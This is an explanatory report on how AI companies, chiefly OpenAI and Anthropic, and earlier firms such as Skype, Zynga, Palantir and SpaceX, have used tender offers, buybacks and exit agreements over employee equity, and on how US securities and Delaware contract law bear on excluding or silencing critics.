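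The company then agrees a price with the buyer, often the one investors paid in the latest funding round. Everyone in the same offer normally gets the same price, so the company can't easily use the price against one person.

The company has much more freedom over eligibility. In *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, a newsletter from the private-share marketplace Augment, Smalera (2026) explains that the company may decide who is eligible and how much each person may sell. Some companies require sellers to have held their equity for a certain time, often two years, while others require a certain length of service. If the engineer resigned after 18 months, she can meet a two-year holding rule by waiting, but she will never meet a two-year service rule. A company can also exclude whole groups, such as people who work for competitors.

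The cap on each person's sale may be a sum of money, a percentage of their shares, or both. If holders still offer more shares than the buyer wants, the company applies a cutback rule, which can reduce everyone's sale by the same percentage or let one group sell first.

Finally, the engineer signs a sale agreement, in which the company may ask her to waive legal claims. The company may also limit the sale to people who signed its exit papers when they left and have followed its policies since. Such conditions leave the most room to single out a critic, because someone at the company has to judge whether she has met them.

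### OpenAI's terms before June 2024

OpenAI held its first tender offer in mid-2021, its second between April and June 2023, and its third between November 2023 and March 2024. The third valued the company at $86 billion, more than three times its valuation in the second, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). In the year to June 2024, employees collected more than $800 million from two sales, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Says Company Could Become Benefit Corporation Akin to Rivals Anthropic* (2024).

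In at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, each current employee could sell up to $10 million of equity, while each former employee could sell only up to $2 million. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer. Those who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tender offer and could sell only directly to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved.

In an internal document that CNBC obtained, OpenAI said that dealing with former employees separately avoided delays for current staff and let the company see how much they wanted to sell before it set terms for everyone else. It said competitors' employees had to sell separately because the law required OpenAI to share certain information with everyone in the same offer. In earlier sales, that information had included unannounced details of its negotiations with Microsoft. This is a good reason not to put a rival's staff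 in the same offer, but it doesn't explain why someone who had left to teach at a university could sell only a fifth as much as a current employee.

Other companies have treated former employees better than current ones. When SoftBank prepared a tender offer for Uber in 2017, Saitto, Lee and Efrati reported that Uber was likely to let current employees sell up to half their shares, with no limit for former employees. A company that wants its staff to stay has a commercial reason to leave them holding shares.

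OpenAI made a more direct threat in its exit papers, telling departing employees with vested units that if they refused to sign the general release, they would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". The release included the lifelong promise not to criticise the company, so OpenAI was offering access to cash in exchange for silence. Sellers also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". This let OpenAI decide whether a critic had broken a policy, although the condition did not mention speech.

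OpenAI said it had not used these powers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had offered all "eligible" current and former employees chances to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". If so, OpenAI had let people sell even after they refused to sign, despite the warning in its exit papers. But the statement covered only people OpenAI considered eligible, and it covered equal treatment only on price, whereas former employees had complained about how much they could sell and when.

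### The promise of June 2024

The former employee who asked OpenAI about forced repurchases in late May 2024 also asked whether it would exclude current or former staff from tender offers "under any circumstances". In mid-June, the company announced new rules through the software it used to manage staff equity. Current and former employees would have the same sales limit, CNBC reported, and people who had joined competitors could take part on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI kept one exception, giving current staff priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

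This was a large improvement, but a promise of equal limits for sellers doesn't oblige OpenAI to invite everyone who holds vested equity, or to hold any sale at all. It is also unclear whether OpenAI dropped the condition that would matter most to a critic, which let the company judge whether a seller had complied with its policies.

### OpenAI's sales since the promise

The table lists the main sales at OpenAI since June 2024, together with Anthropic's two.

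| Sale | Company valuation | Amount | Cap per person | Former employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million | Eligible, but behind current staff if too many wanted to sell |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million | Took part |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Unclear | Took part |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5 billion | Unclear | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million | Eligible after two years' service |
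| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion | Below the $5–6 billion that investors wanted | Unclear | Eligible, but other conditions unclear |

OpenAI has held other sales. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites The Information's count of at least eight between 2021 and June 2026, worth more than $9 billion to employees.

The SoftBank purchase of December 2024 was the first big test of the promise. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024), about 400 current and former employees could take part. All of them met the two-year holding rule, and each could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI guaranteed that current employees could sell the full amount but guaranteed former employees only $2 million.

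Whether current employees could sell before former employees could have mattered, because eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell and SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion. Suppose 130 current and 70 former employees had each wanted to sell $10 million. If the current employees had gone first, they would have sold $1.3 billion, leaving $300 million for the former employees, or about $4.3 million each. If OpenAI had cut everyone back equally, each person would have sold $8 million.

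OpenAI kept its word on this exception, which it had announced in June, but the $2 million it guaranteed to a former employee was no more than the cap under the old rules. The priority rule may not have hurt former employees. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts the total sold in OpenAI's 2024 tender offer at $1.5 billion, slightly less than SoftBank was willing to buy.

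The new rules also seem to have opened the sale to former employees who now work for competitors. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, appeared to qualify if they still owned OpenAI equity. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees were taking part.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI first planned to let current and former employees sell about $6 billion of shares in the October 2025 sale, to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer. More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion. The company had tripled the per-person cap to $30 million at investors' request, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. About 75 people sold the maximum, for a total of about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the money.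 The two-year holding rule still applied. OpenAI had reportedly authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so it is unlikely that it had to reduce anyone's sale to make room for current staff.

In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees instead of bringing in outside investors, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg. This may affect how generous future terms are, because outside investors who want more stock have a reason to push for higher caps and wider eligibility, as they did in 2025. By contrast, a company buying its own shares spends cash it could have used for computing or salaries.

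OpenAI appears to have kept the promise. Former employees took part in all three sales, and in 2024 they had the same nominal cap as current staff. It is less certain that they had the same cap in 2025 and 2026. It is also unclear whether OpenAI excluded anyone who met the general rules, because that can't be determined from a total for the whole sale.

### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic held its first sale in 2025 and offered current and former employees the same terms. Anyone with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. The service rule excluded people who had left before two years, regardless of what they later said about the company.

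The second sale was much larger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in early February that Anthropic planned to let "some employees" sell. Gülen's *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by the end of the month Anthropic had opened the sale to current and former employees and expected it to total $5 billion to $6 billion. It is unclear what length of service Anthropic required this time or how much each person could sell.

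Employees sold less than investors wanted to buy. Smalera attributes this to employees choosing to keep their equity, and 金融界 suggests that some expected a better price after a listing. They had good reason to wait, because by mid-April investors were offering to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026).

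If Anthropic had excluded a critic from that sale, she might have ended up richer on paper, because she would have kept shares that more than doubled in value. Exclusion hurts most when the price later falls or when the holder needs cash soon, for example to pay a tax bill or a lawyer. Someone who has just left a well-paid job after a dispute is more likely than most holders to need cash soon.

Since Anthropic's listing, its staff no longer have to rely on tender offers. OpenAI's still do.

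### Giving equity to charity

OpenAI also controlled whether employees could give their equity away. According to HR Grapevine (2025), it let them donate some of their vested equity to charity only in 2021 and 2022. In 2024, internal messages described future donation rounds as likely to be open "to active employees only", with no guarantee that they would happen. CNBC reported that the new sale rules of June 2024 did not settle the matter.

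Equity donations to charity resumed at OpenAI in November 2025. Field reports in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that the company's equity team told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could take part. Many had grown frustrated during the long wait.

A donor who gives shares directly to a charity can usually avoid capital gains tax on their growth. If she has to sell them first, she may owe the tax, and if the company doesn't let her sell either, the charity has to wait. At OpenAI, the wait probably increased the value of many gifts, because the share price in staff sales rose from $210 in December 2024 to about $430 in October 2025, but that does little for a donor who wanted to fund work in 2023.

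Control over donations could discourage criticism even from people who care little about their own wealth. An employee who has promised $5 million to a malaria charity might be willing to lose that money herself but keep quiet so that the charity gets it. She might even think silence is the more ethical choice.

OpenAI stopped donations by everyone, and HR Grapevine reports that the programme was on hold while the company completed its restructuring, so the pause is not evidence that OpenAI was punishing critics. A rule that let the company approve some donors or charities and refuse others would be a bigger risk to critics, especially to a former employee who wanted to fund a group that campaigns against the company.

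### How exclusion can punish someone who keeps all her shares

Suppose the engineer publishes an article about weak safety testing at her former company, and the company leaves her out of its next tender offer. She keeps all 3,000 shares, so the company can truthfully say it has taken nothing from her. But she gets no cash, while a former colleague with the same holding sells 1,000 shares for $200,000.

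In May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity. That could be true even if the company had carried out the threat in its exit papers by barring people who refused to sign from every sale. Someone barred this way would keep her shares, but if she had no other way to sell them, they would be worth little to her until the company listed or another company bought it.

Exclusion is still milder than cancellation in most cases, especially when a listing is near. In its exit papers, OpenAI threatened to exclude people only from sales it arranged "as a private company". If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 as planned, a critic who misses a sale now may have to wait months for cash, rather than the years she could have expected in 2021, when no listing was in sight.

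A company can exclude a critic from more than one share sale. Once it cancels her shares, it has no further financial hold over her, but if it leaves her out of one sale, she may stop criticising it in the hope of joining the next. An employee who has never criticised the company has the same incentive to stay quiet before every sale.

A company can also easily disguise the exclusion of a critic. It could decide that she has broken a confidentiality policy, and she might not hear about the sale until it is over.

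### Whether any AI company has excluded a critic

There is no documented case of an AI company excluding someone from a share sale because of what they said. The closest evidence is from OpenAI, which reserved the power to exclude people and threatened at least one departing employee with exclusion after he refused his first exit agreement. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also reserved the power to bar sellers. OpenAI once set a lower cap on sales by former employees, which reduced how much the critics among them could sell but applied equally to those who had never criticised the company.

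The lack of a known case is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not excluded prominent critics from its share sales since 2024. Several former employees have criticised the company openly, and reporters have followed its treatment of staff equity closely, so a well-known critic who was left out would probably have told someone. The lack of a known case is weaker evidence about earlier years, when many former employees had promised to keep their exit terms secret, and it is little evidence about smaller AI companies, whose share sales get less attention.

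Companies have a practical reason not to punish critics by excluding them from share sales. Larry Albukerk, whose firm EB Exchange helps technology workers sell private shares, told CNBC that companies have wide latitude over tender offers if the contract allows it, but that treating former employees as opponents can damage morale. Current employees know they will leave one day too. A company that excluded a critic would have to expect them to find out and wonder whether their own equity was worth as much as it had told them.

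That deterrent is weaker if the company can exclude someone quietly. Companies don't normally publish their invitation lists, so the engineer might have to sue to find out whether people with similar holdings and service were invited.

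## Earlier cases at Skype, Zynga, Palantir and SpaceX

OpenAI says it never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell at $0. Other technology companies have gone further. In 2011, the internet calling company Skype took back a former employee's vested options, leaving him no profit on them, and the games company Zynga reportedly told some staff to surrender stock or lose their jobs. Both companies wanted the equity itself. Palantir, a data-analysis company, and SpaceX set conditions on share sales, and those conditions could also affect what people said.

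### Skype: vested options bought back at cost

In November 2009, investors including the private equity firm Silver Lake bought control of Skype from eBay. Yee Lee, a product manager, joined the following March and received options on 750 shares at $255.52 each. *Skype* (Primack, 2011) reported that he resigned about a year later to join a startup. A fifth of his options had vested, and he assumed he could keep those 150. In *How employees get screwed in private equity deals* (Lee, 2011), he wrote that a Skype lawyer had sent him a letter saying the vested options had "no financial value".

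Lee had agreed to this without realising it. Skype's *Stock Option Grant Agreement* (2010), which he published, mentions repurchase only in the last sentence of a long clause and gives no price. The terms were in a separate agreement governing the partnership that held staff shares. In it, Skype (2010) agreed to pay market value if it dismissed an employee without cause, or if the employee resigned more than five years after the 2009 buyout. If the employee resigned earlier, or if Skype dismissed them for cause, it could pay the lower of the market value and what the employee had paid for the shares.

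Lee would have had to spend $38,328 to exercise his 150 options, and Skype could then have bought the shares from him for the same amount. Some employees exercise options without cash by giving up part of the shares to cover the price. Skype's contract treated the cost of the remaining shares as zero, so the company could have taken them for nothing.

Skype did use this power. In a passage quoted in The Register's *Does it pay to be bad?* (2011), the company said it intended to buy back vested shares at the exercise price. It had to do so before Microsoft's $8.5 billion purchase of Skype closed, because the repurchase right ended then. Former employees who still held shares after that could have expected part of the purchase price.

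How much Lee lost is uncertain. Microsoft was paying about three times Skype's $2.7 billion valuation in the 2009 deal. If the shares had risen from his exercise price in the same proportion, his 150 options would have been worth roughly $80,000 after he paid to exercise them. The figure could be quite different, because the price of a whole company also reflects its debts. A commenter under the post, apparently Lee, called the loss an "expensive lesson" and said that some former colleagues had lost life-changing sums after exchanging eBay stock units for Skype options. However, a source told Primack that many former eBay employees had the usual Silicon Valley terms.

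Lee lost his options because he resigned, and nothing suggests that Skype was punishing him for something he had said. But under the same terms, an employee who resigned in protest would have lost the whole gain on her vested options, while one who stayed and argued until Skype dismissed her without cause would have been entitled to market value. Skype could still demand most of that money back if it later decided that it had had cause to dismiss her, or if she broke certain promises in the equity plan, such as one not to compete.

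Primack (2011), in *Defending Skype and private equity*, published a defence of Skype's terms by a lawyer who worked for neither the company nor its investors. The lawyer argued that someone who leaves should not profit from growth that others create afterwards. If her options cost $20 a share and the shares are worth $25 when she quits, she should get $5 a share and no more. This is a good argument for repurchase at market value, but Skype's terms would have given her nothing, and the lawyer conceded that his argument was weaker in that case. He defended repurchase at cost instead on the principle that only people who stay until the company is sold should share in the reward. He estimated that about a fifth of private equity deals still used a five-year rule like Skype's and said that two or three years was more typical.

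Primack answered that a company with that principle could let nothing vest until the end. Employees would then have known what to expect. Skype instead let Lee's options vest in stages, as startups do, but over five years rather than the usual four. In more than 15 years of working in Silicon Valley, Lee had never seen a clause that let a company take back vested options. Skype's grant agreement also required staff in Estonia to accept that none of the terms were "imbalanced or harmful" to them and to give up any right to dispute the terms in court.

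Around the same time, Skype dismissed several executives shortly before the Microsoft deal closed. The timing made their options worth less than if they had stayed until the closing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skype reportedly fires some execs before Microsoft deal closes* (2011), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. One of them was Anne Gillespie, the head of human resources, who is named as Skype's signatory on Lee's grant agreement.

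### Zynga: surrender stock or lose the job

Zynga's early employees mostly had options that vested over four years. The company's power came from its freedom to dismiss them, so it didn't need an unusual contract.

In early 2010, as chief executive Mark Pincus began preparing Zynga to go public, he and other executives decided they had given some early employees too much stock. They began demanding that certain employees give back part of it or lose their jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Fox News' *Zynga leans on workers to surrender pre-IPO shares*. When the report appeared in November 2011, investors expected the listing to value Zynga at up to $20 billion. CBS News' *Zynga demands employees return stock or get fired* noted that the executives wanted only unvested stock.

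Primack (2011), in *Zynga's stock 'scandal'*, did not dispute the Journal's facts but thought the company had behaved acceptably. By his account, Pincus often moved underperforming employees to more junior jobs and cut their unvested options to match. Most companies would have dismissed these employees, who would then have lost all their unvested options.

That defence works only if Zynga would otherwise have dismissed these people. Suppose an engineer has unvested units worth $260,000, and her employer tells her to give back half or leave. The deal saves her job and $130,000 if the company was about to dismiss her, but costs her $130,000 if it would have kept her anyway. She can't easily tell which is true, and she risks losing the full $260,000 if she refuses.

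No report suggests that Zynga chose people because of anything they had said. But an employer could use the same threat to demand silence, and an employee might accept that more readily because she would keep all her stock. It would also leave less evidence, since Zynga's employees could point to the stock they had given up, while someone who agrees in a private conversation to stop raising a problem may have no proof of the exchange.

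### Palantir: conditions for joining a share sale

In 2016, Palantir offered to buy up to $225 million of common stock from current and former employees at $7.40 a share, according to BuzzFeed News' *Palantir To Buy Up To $225 Million Of Stock From Employees*. Each person could sell up to 12.5% of their equity or $500,000 worth, whichever was lower. Someone with 100,000 shares could sell 12,500 of them for $92,500.

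Former employees had to sign a special agreement first. BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Seeks To Muzzle Former Employees* described its terms from a confidential copy, and several of them dealt with speech:

- Sellers remained bound by any confidentiality agreements they had signed during or after their time at Palantir.
- They could not make a public statement that revealed confidential information about Palantir, its executives or its directors without written approval from the company's media team. This included posts on social media.
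- If a reporter sent them a question about Palantir, they had to notify the company immediately and forward a copy within three business days.
- They had to keep the agreement itself secret, and they could discuss the sale only with their spouses and lawyers.

They also gave up all legal claims against Palantir, including any over their dismissal, and promised not to recruit its staff for 12 months. An arbitrator, not a jury, would settle any dispute about the agreement.

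These terms were narrower than the lifelong promise not to criticise that OpenAI required. As BuzzFeed News described them, they left a former Palantir employee free to argue in public that the company's work was harmful, as long as she revealed nothing confidential. But the duty to report press inquiries went further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. If a reporter asked her about a faulty product, she had to tell Palantir about the question even if she refused to answer it. Palantir would then learn what the reporter was investigating, and a former employee could not help the reporter anonymously without breaking her contract.

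Former employees faced these conditions when they wanted to sell shares, whether or not they had done anything wrong, and some had left Palantir long before. A company that controls share sales can ask a former employee for new promises each time it holds a sale, even if she refused to sign exit papers when she left.

A former employee who refused to sign could try to sell through an outside broker, but this was difficult. Palantir had warned staff against selling to outsiders, according to BuzzFeed News' *Ex-Palantir Employees Are Struggling To Sell Their Shares*. In BuzzFeed News' *Trump's Election Boosted Demand For Palantir Shares, Investor Says*, an investor at Manhattan Venture Partners, which helps people buy startup shares, called the market for Palantir stock "dead" for most of 2016. The investor partly blamed an earlier BuzzFeed News article revealing that Palantir was losing major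 clients. Shareholders who talked to the press therefore risked lowering the price of their own stock, whatever they had signed.

Palantir didn't owe anyone a buyback. It offered former employees a benefit in return for new promises, whereas OpenAI made people sign to keep equity they had already earned. But many former Palantir employees needed the sale, because much of their past pay was in stock they could not easily sell. The company had stayed private for 12 years, and until shortly before the sale it had capped salaries well below what leading engineers could earn elsewhere and paid employees heavily in options.

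The contract limited the offer to "certain" former employees and did not specify how Palantir chose them. That would have let the company leave out a critic, but BuzzFeed News did not report that it had done so, or that it had enforced the press rules against anyone who signed.

### SpaceX: a ban from sales for "dishonesty"

In March 2024, TechCrunch reported that internal SpaceX documents allowed the company to buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, whatever the reason. If it had dismissed the person "for cause", it could pay $0. It could also ban current and former employees from tender offers if it judged that they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies.

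For six months after leaving, a former SpaceX employee could not be sure of keeping her vested shares. After that, SpaceX could still ban her from the share sales it usually held twice a year, and she would have to wait for a stock market listing. A risk document given to employees as recently as 2020 warned that SpaceX's common stock might never have a public market. One former employee told TechCrunch that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time". SpaceX staff paid tax on their shares when they received them, so a banned employee might also have paid tax on shares she could not sell.

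Neither power is explicitly about criticism, but SpaceX could use either one against a critic. A company's written policies usually cover confidentiality and contact with the press, so a former employee who describes a safety problem to a reporter may well have broken one. "Dishonesty" is even broader. If she says publicly that a test failed and SpaceX says it succeeded, the company could treat her statement as dishonest and exclude her from the next sale without proving in court that she lied.

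Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that it was unusual to exclude people from a tender offer for misconduct, and unusual for a conventional startup to have a right to buy back vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong. According to one former employee, SpaceX also pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, "either with a carrot, or a stick if they have one".

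TechCrunch's sources said the terms had a chilling effect on staff. This is more direct evidence about speech than anything from Skype or Zynga, but the sources are unnamed, and former employees who contact a reporter about their contracts may be unhappier than most. One former employee said staff often did not know about the dishonesty condition when they signed up to the company's equity software. TechCrunch did not identify anyone SpaceX had banned from a sale or bought out for nothing.

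These terms matter to AI staff because xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, but it is unclear how far they apply to people who came from xAI. In December 2024, SpaceX adopted a new plan for future grants, the *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2024), and left the terms of earlier awards unchanged. Staff with older SpaceX awards may therefore still hold them on the terms that TechCrunch saw, while xAI employees who received new SpaceX grants after the merger would normally come under the 2024 plan. A ban from tender offers has also been a much weaker threat since SpaceX went public in June 2026.

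### Cases about money and cases about speech

Skype and Zynga took equity from staff, or threatened to, in disputes about money. Their conduct is good evidence that a company will take equity from its staff when a sale or listing makes it valuable, even if doing so somewhat harms its reputation, but weak evidence that a company would do the same to a critic. Skype applied a general rule about resignation, and its investors had an obvious financial reason to enforce it.

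Skype and Zynga both defended themselves. A Skype spokesman said of Lee, "You've got to be in it to win it," and said the clause was meant to retain good people, according to a Reuters report quoted in TWAndrews (2011), *Skype options turn out to be worthless*, an online forum thread. Silver Lake declined to comment. Primack (2011), in *Skype’s stock situation*, pointed out that Lee had complained on his blog, not in court. Zynga refused to comment for Marketplace's *Zynga wants employee shares back* (2011), but Pincus wrote to staff that the Journal had shown the company's "meritocracy" in a "false and skewed light". In the memo, reproduced in Primack (2011), *Mark Pincus memo to Zynga employees*, he called the story hearsay but did not specifically deny that Zynga had asked people to return stock.

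Palantir's terms were partly about speech, and SpaceX's could easily be used against speech. Neither company responded to reporters' requests for comment. Unlike OpenAI in 2024, none of the four is known to have withdrawn its terms because of press coverage. SpaceX's new plan came nine months after TechCrunch's report, but its old plan was due to expire in March 2025, so the report may not have prompted the change.

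There is no documented case of any of the four companies taking people's equity, or excluding them from a sale, because of what they said. Such a case would be harder to discover than Lee's. Lee could publish Skype's letter and his contract because the company had already taken his options and had nothing left to withhold. Former Palantir employees who joined the buyback had promised to keep its terms secret, and they probably still held at least seven-eighths of their shares, which they might want to sell in the next buyback.

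## What securities, company and contract law allow

If a private company cancels a critic's equity, buys it back cheaply or leaves her out of a share sale, she can sue, but ordinary business law often won't help her. Her case is strongest if the company took equity she had already earned, particularly if she works in California, and weakest if it only left her out of a sale. Whistleblower statutes can protect critics whatever their contracts allow, but only if they reported certain kinds of wrongdoing in certain ways.

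### Who must be allowed into a share sale

A buyer who makes a tender offer for a class of a public company's stock must open it to everyone who owns that class, under the "all-holders" rule. A companion rule entitles each seller to the highest price the buyer pays anyone. The SEC (1986) adopted the all-holders rule in response to a takeover fight the year before. The oil company Unocal had offered to buy back shares from every shareholder except Mesa Petroleum, which was trying to take it over, and the Delaware Supreme Court had allowed the exclusion.

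A critic would want this protection, but most private companies are exempt from the rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tender offers by issuers* (2016), the rule applies to a company buying its own shares only if the company has registered a class of stock with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. Most private companies meet neither condition, according to *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields. The version of the rule for outside buyers also depends on registration. A company normally registers its shares when it lists them, so the rule now covers tender offers for Anthropic's and SpaceX's listed stock. OpenAI is still private and presumably remains exempt.

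Regulation 14E, a more basic set of rules, covers all tender offers, including those for private shares. SEC staff confirmed in the *Manual of Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations* that it applies "in all events" even when the buyer is a company's own employee share plan. The buyer must keep the offer open for a minimum period, announce changes and pay promptly, and must not mislead shareholders. The SEC's *Regulation 14E* also restricts trading on secret information about an offer.

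None of these rules entitles a shareholder to be invited to a share sale. Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples asks whether her former company is planning one. She may have a claim for fraud if the company lies and she sells her shares cheaply to someone else as a result. But she has no claim under Regulation 14E if the company truthfully tells her that a sale is coming and that she isn't eligible.

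Some share sales may fall outside even Regulation 14E. According to WBD's *Tender Offer Rules & Regulations*, a law firm podcast, no statute or rule defines a tender offer, and courts often apply an eight-factor test named after the Wellman case. Among other things, they ask whether the buyer approached many shareholders, offered all of them fixed terms and gave them a deadline. A company that privately negotiates with four former employees it favors may not be making a tender offer.

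A 2026 SEC order cut the minimum period for certain tender offers from 20 business days to 10, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Order Permits Shorter Tender Offer Timelines* (2026). The rules on who can take part did not change. For private shares, the shorter period is available only if the buyer is the company or its wholly owned subsidiary. Goodwin's *SEC Shortens Minimum Tender Offer Period for Certain Private and Public Company* (2026) lists other conditions, including a fixed cash price. A critic left out of a company-run sale may now have only two weeks to hear about it, find a lawyer and ask a court to intervene. Gunderson Dettmer expects the change to encourage more private companies to run sales themselves.

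Company law gives the engineer another argument, because directors owe duties to shareholders and must act in good faith. But Delaware doesn't require directors to give every shareholder the same chance to sell. In *Nixon v. Blackwell* (1993), the state's Supreme Court allowed a private company to give employee shareholders ways to cash out that it did not offer other shareholders. A director's decision to exclude someone purely out of spite would be harder to defend, but the engineer would have to prove the spite, and the company would probably point to a general eligibility rule. If she holds only options or undelivered RSUs, she isn't yet a shareholder and may not be able to make this argument.

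### Delaware's rulings on forfeiture for competition

Many US companies incorporate in Delaware and choose its law for their equity agreements, wherever their staff live. Delaware's courts have recently made it much easier for companies to take equity or deferred pay from people who leave for a competitor. A company could write a similar condition about speech, so those rulings also matter to current and former staff who criticize it.

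The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm organised as a limited partnership, owed departing partners money in instalments over four years. The partnership agreement let it stop paying anyone who competed with it during that time. Six partners resigned, and the firm decided that each had begun competing within a year. Each lost between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million. A lower court found the provision unreasonable, largely because it lasted four years, and ordered the firm to pay.

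The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Delaware courts review an ordinary non-compete for reasonableness because it can stop someone from working, but Cantor Fitzgerald's former partners could work wherever they liked if they gave up the money. Under this "employee choice" approach, a court enforces the bargain as written unless it finds "unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances".

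The former partners also argued that the forfeiture was a penalty. Courts usually refuse to enforce a contract term that makes someone pay far more for breaking a promise than the other side lost. But the court treated not competing as a condition of being paid, not as a promise that the partners had broken. The firm therefore didn't have to justify the $5 million forfeiture by showing that their new jobs had caused it a loss.

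The ruling could be read narrowly, because the plaintiffs were senior financiers and Delaware's limited partnership statute strongly favours freedom of contract. The statute permits penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary commercial contract could not contain, according to the law firm McCarter & English's note *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies That Forfeiture for Competition Provisions Are Distinct From*. Delaware's statute on limited liability companies, the form OpenAI used for its PPUs, has a similar provision.

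Eleven months later, the court rejected the narrow reading in a case about an ordinary company's RSUs. Robert Rutledge managed a Florida plant for LKQ, a car parts company, on a salary of $109,000. His RSU agreements required him to give up his units, shares and any money from selling them if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He resigned in April 2021 and soon joined a competitor. LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

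In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Delaware's chief justice, Seitz (2024), held that the employee choice approach covers RSUs and that a company can use it to recover money an employee has already received. He left open an exception for a clawback that lasts so long and causes such hardship that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling, then applied it in *LKQ Corp. v. Rutledge* and declined to review the RSU terms for reasonableness. It expected any exception to apply "only in the most extraordinary of circumstances", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It did not order Rutledge to pay, because a lower court still had to determine whether he had broken the agreements.

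Rutledge had made much the same promise in a separate non-compete agreement under Illinois law, but the federal courts refused to enforce that agreement because it was too broad. The company therefore could not use it to stop him from working for a competitor. It kept its claim to the proceeds from his stock because Delaware law treats a forfeiture term, which leaves an employee free to work, more leniently than a non-compete agreement.

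Under terms like LKQ's, the engineer could lose the money from shares she had already sold as well as her unsold shares. If she had sold 1,000 shares for $200,000 and still held 2,000 worth $400,000, joining a competitor within nine months could cost her the full $600,000. An AI researcher who leaves over safety could face this loss because she may want to do the same work at another developer. LKQ's terms also covered working for a business "otherwise prejudicial to" the company's interests. An AI company might try to apply such wording to an organisation that campaigns against it, although a court might not accept that a charity is a business.

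### Losing the equity but keeping the promises

A third Delaware case concerned whether a former employee's promises to the company still bind him after it has taken his equity. Alan Doorly received units in North American Fire, a fire safety company, in return for promising not to compete, recruit its staff or misuse confidential information. The company dismissed him in December 2023 after discovering that he had set up a competitor. It classed the dismissal as for cause, so he automatically lost all his units, vested and unvested. The company then sued to enforce his promises.

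In March 2025, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the contract claims. It reasoned that Doorly had made the promises in exchange for the units, so they no longer bound him once the company had taken the units back. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on February 3, 2026, in *North American Fire Ultimate Holdings, LP v. Doorly*. Each side must give something of value when they make a contract, and the units had value then, so it didn't matter that Doorly later lost them.

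The 2025 ruling would have given companies a reason not to cancel a critic's equity, because doing so could have freed her from the promises she made in return for it. That reason has largely gone, since a company could now cancel the engineer's shares and still sue her for breaking a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause in the same agreement. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether North American Fire's forfeiture was valid or whether Doorly's promises were reasonable enough to enforce.

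### Whether the same reasoning covers speech

The Delaware rulings concerned competition, but a court could extend them to a condition that an employee loses her equity if she criticises the company. Such a condition resembles the term in *Cantor Fitzgerald* in one respect, because she can still publish whatever she likes if she accepts losing the equity. The First Amendment doesn't readily protect her, since it restrains the government and not private employers.

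Under Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement, former partners could lose their payments for disparaging the firm to the media within a year of leaving, as well as for competing with it. The managing partner decided, "in its sole and absolute discretion" but in good faith, whether someone had disparaged the firm. However, the Delaware Supreme Court's reasoning dealt with competition, so the case does not establish that a firm may withhold pay because someone talked to a reporter.

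A critic could argue that silence harms people outside the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that agreements which "offend public policy or harm the public" are void. If an engineer knows that a widely used AI system failed a safety test and keeps quiet to protect $600,000, its users bear the risk without having agreed to it. In *LKQ*, Seitz defended forfeiture partly because such terms "do not deprive the public of the employee's services", but an effective speech condition does deprive the public of what the employee knows.

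The company could answer that forfeiture for competition also harms outsiders, because customers have less choice when an employee does not join a competitor for fear of losing her stock, yet the court enforced those terms. The company could add that she can still report wrongdoing to the authorities. A judge who takes freedom of contract as seriously as Delaware's judges do might well accept this answer.

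The critic's better argument is that the employee had no real choice. An employee can usually tell whether a new job is with a competitor and can wait nine months before taking it, but she can't be sure which sentences her former employer will consider disparaging. If the ban lasts for life, as OpenAI's did, she can't wait it out either. The employee choice doctrine also assumes that she left voluntarily, so it fits badly if the company dismissed her.

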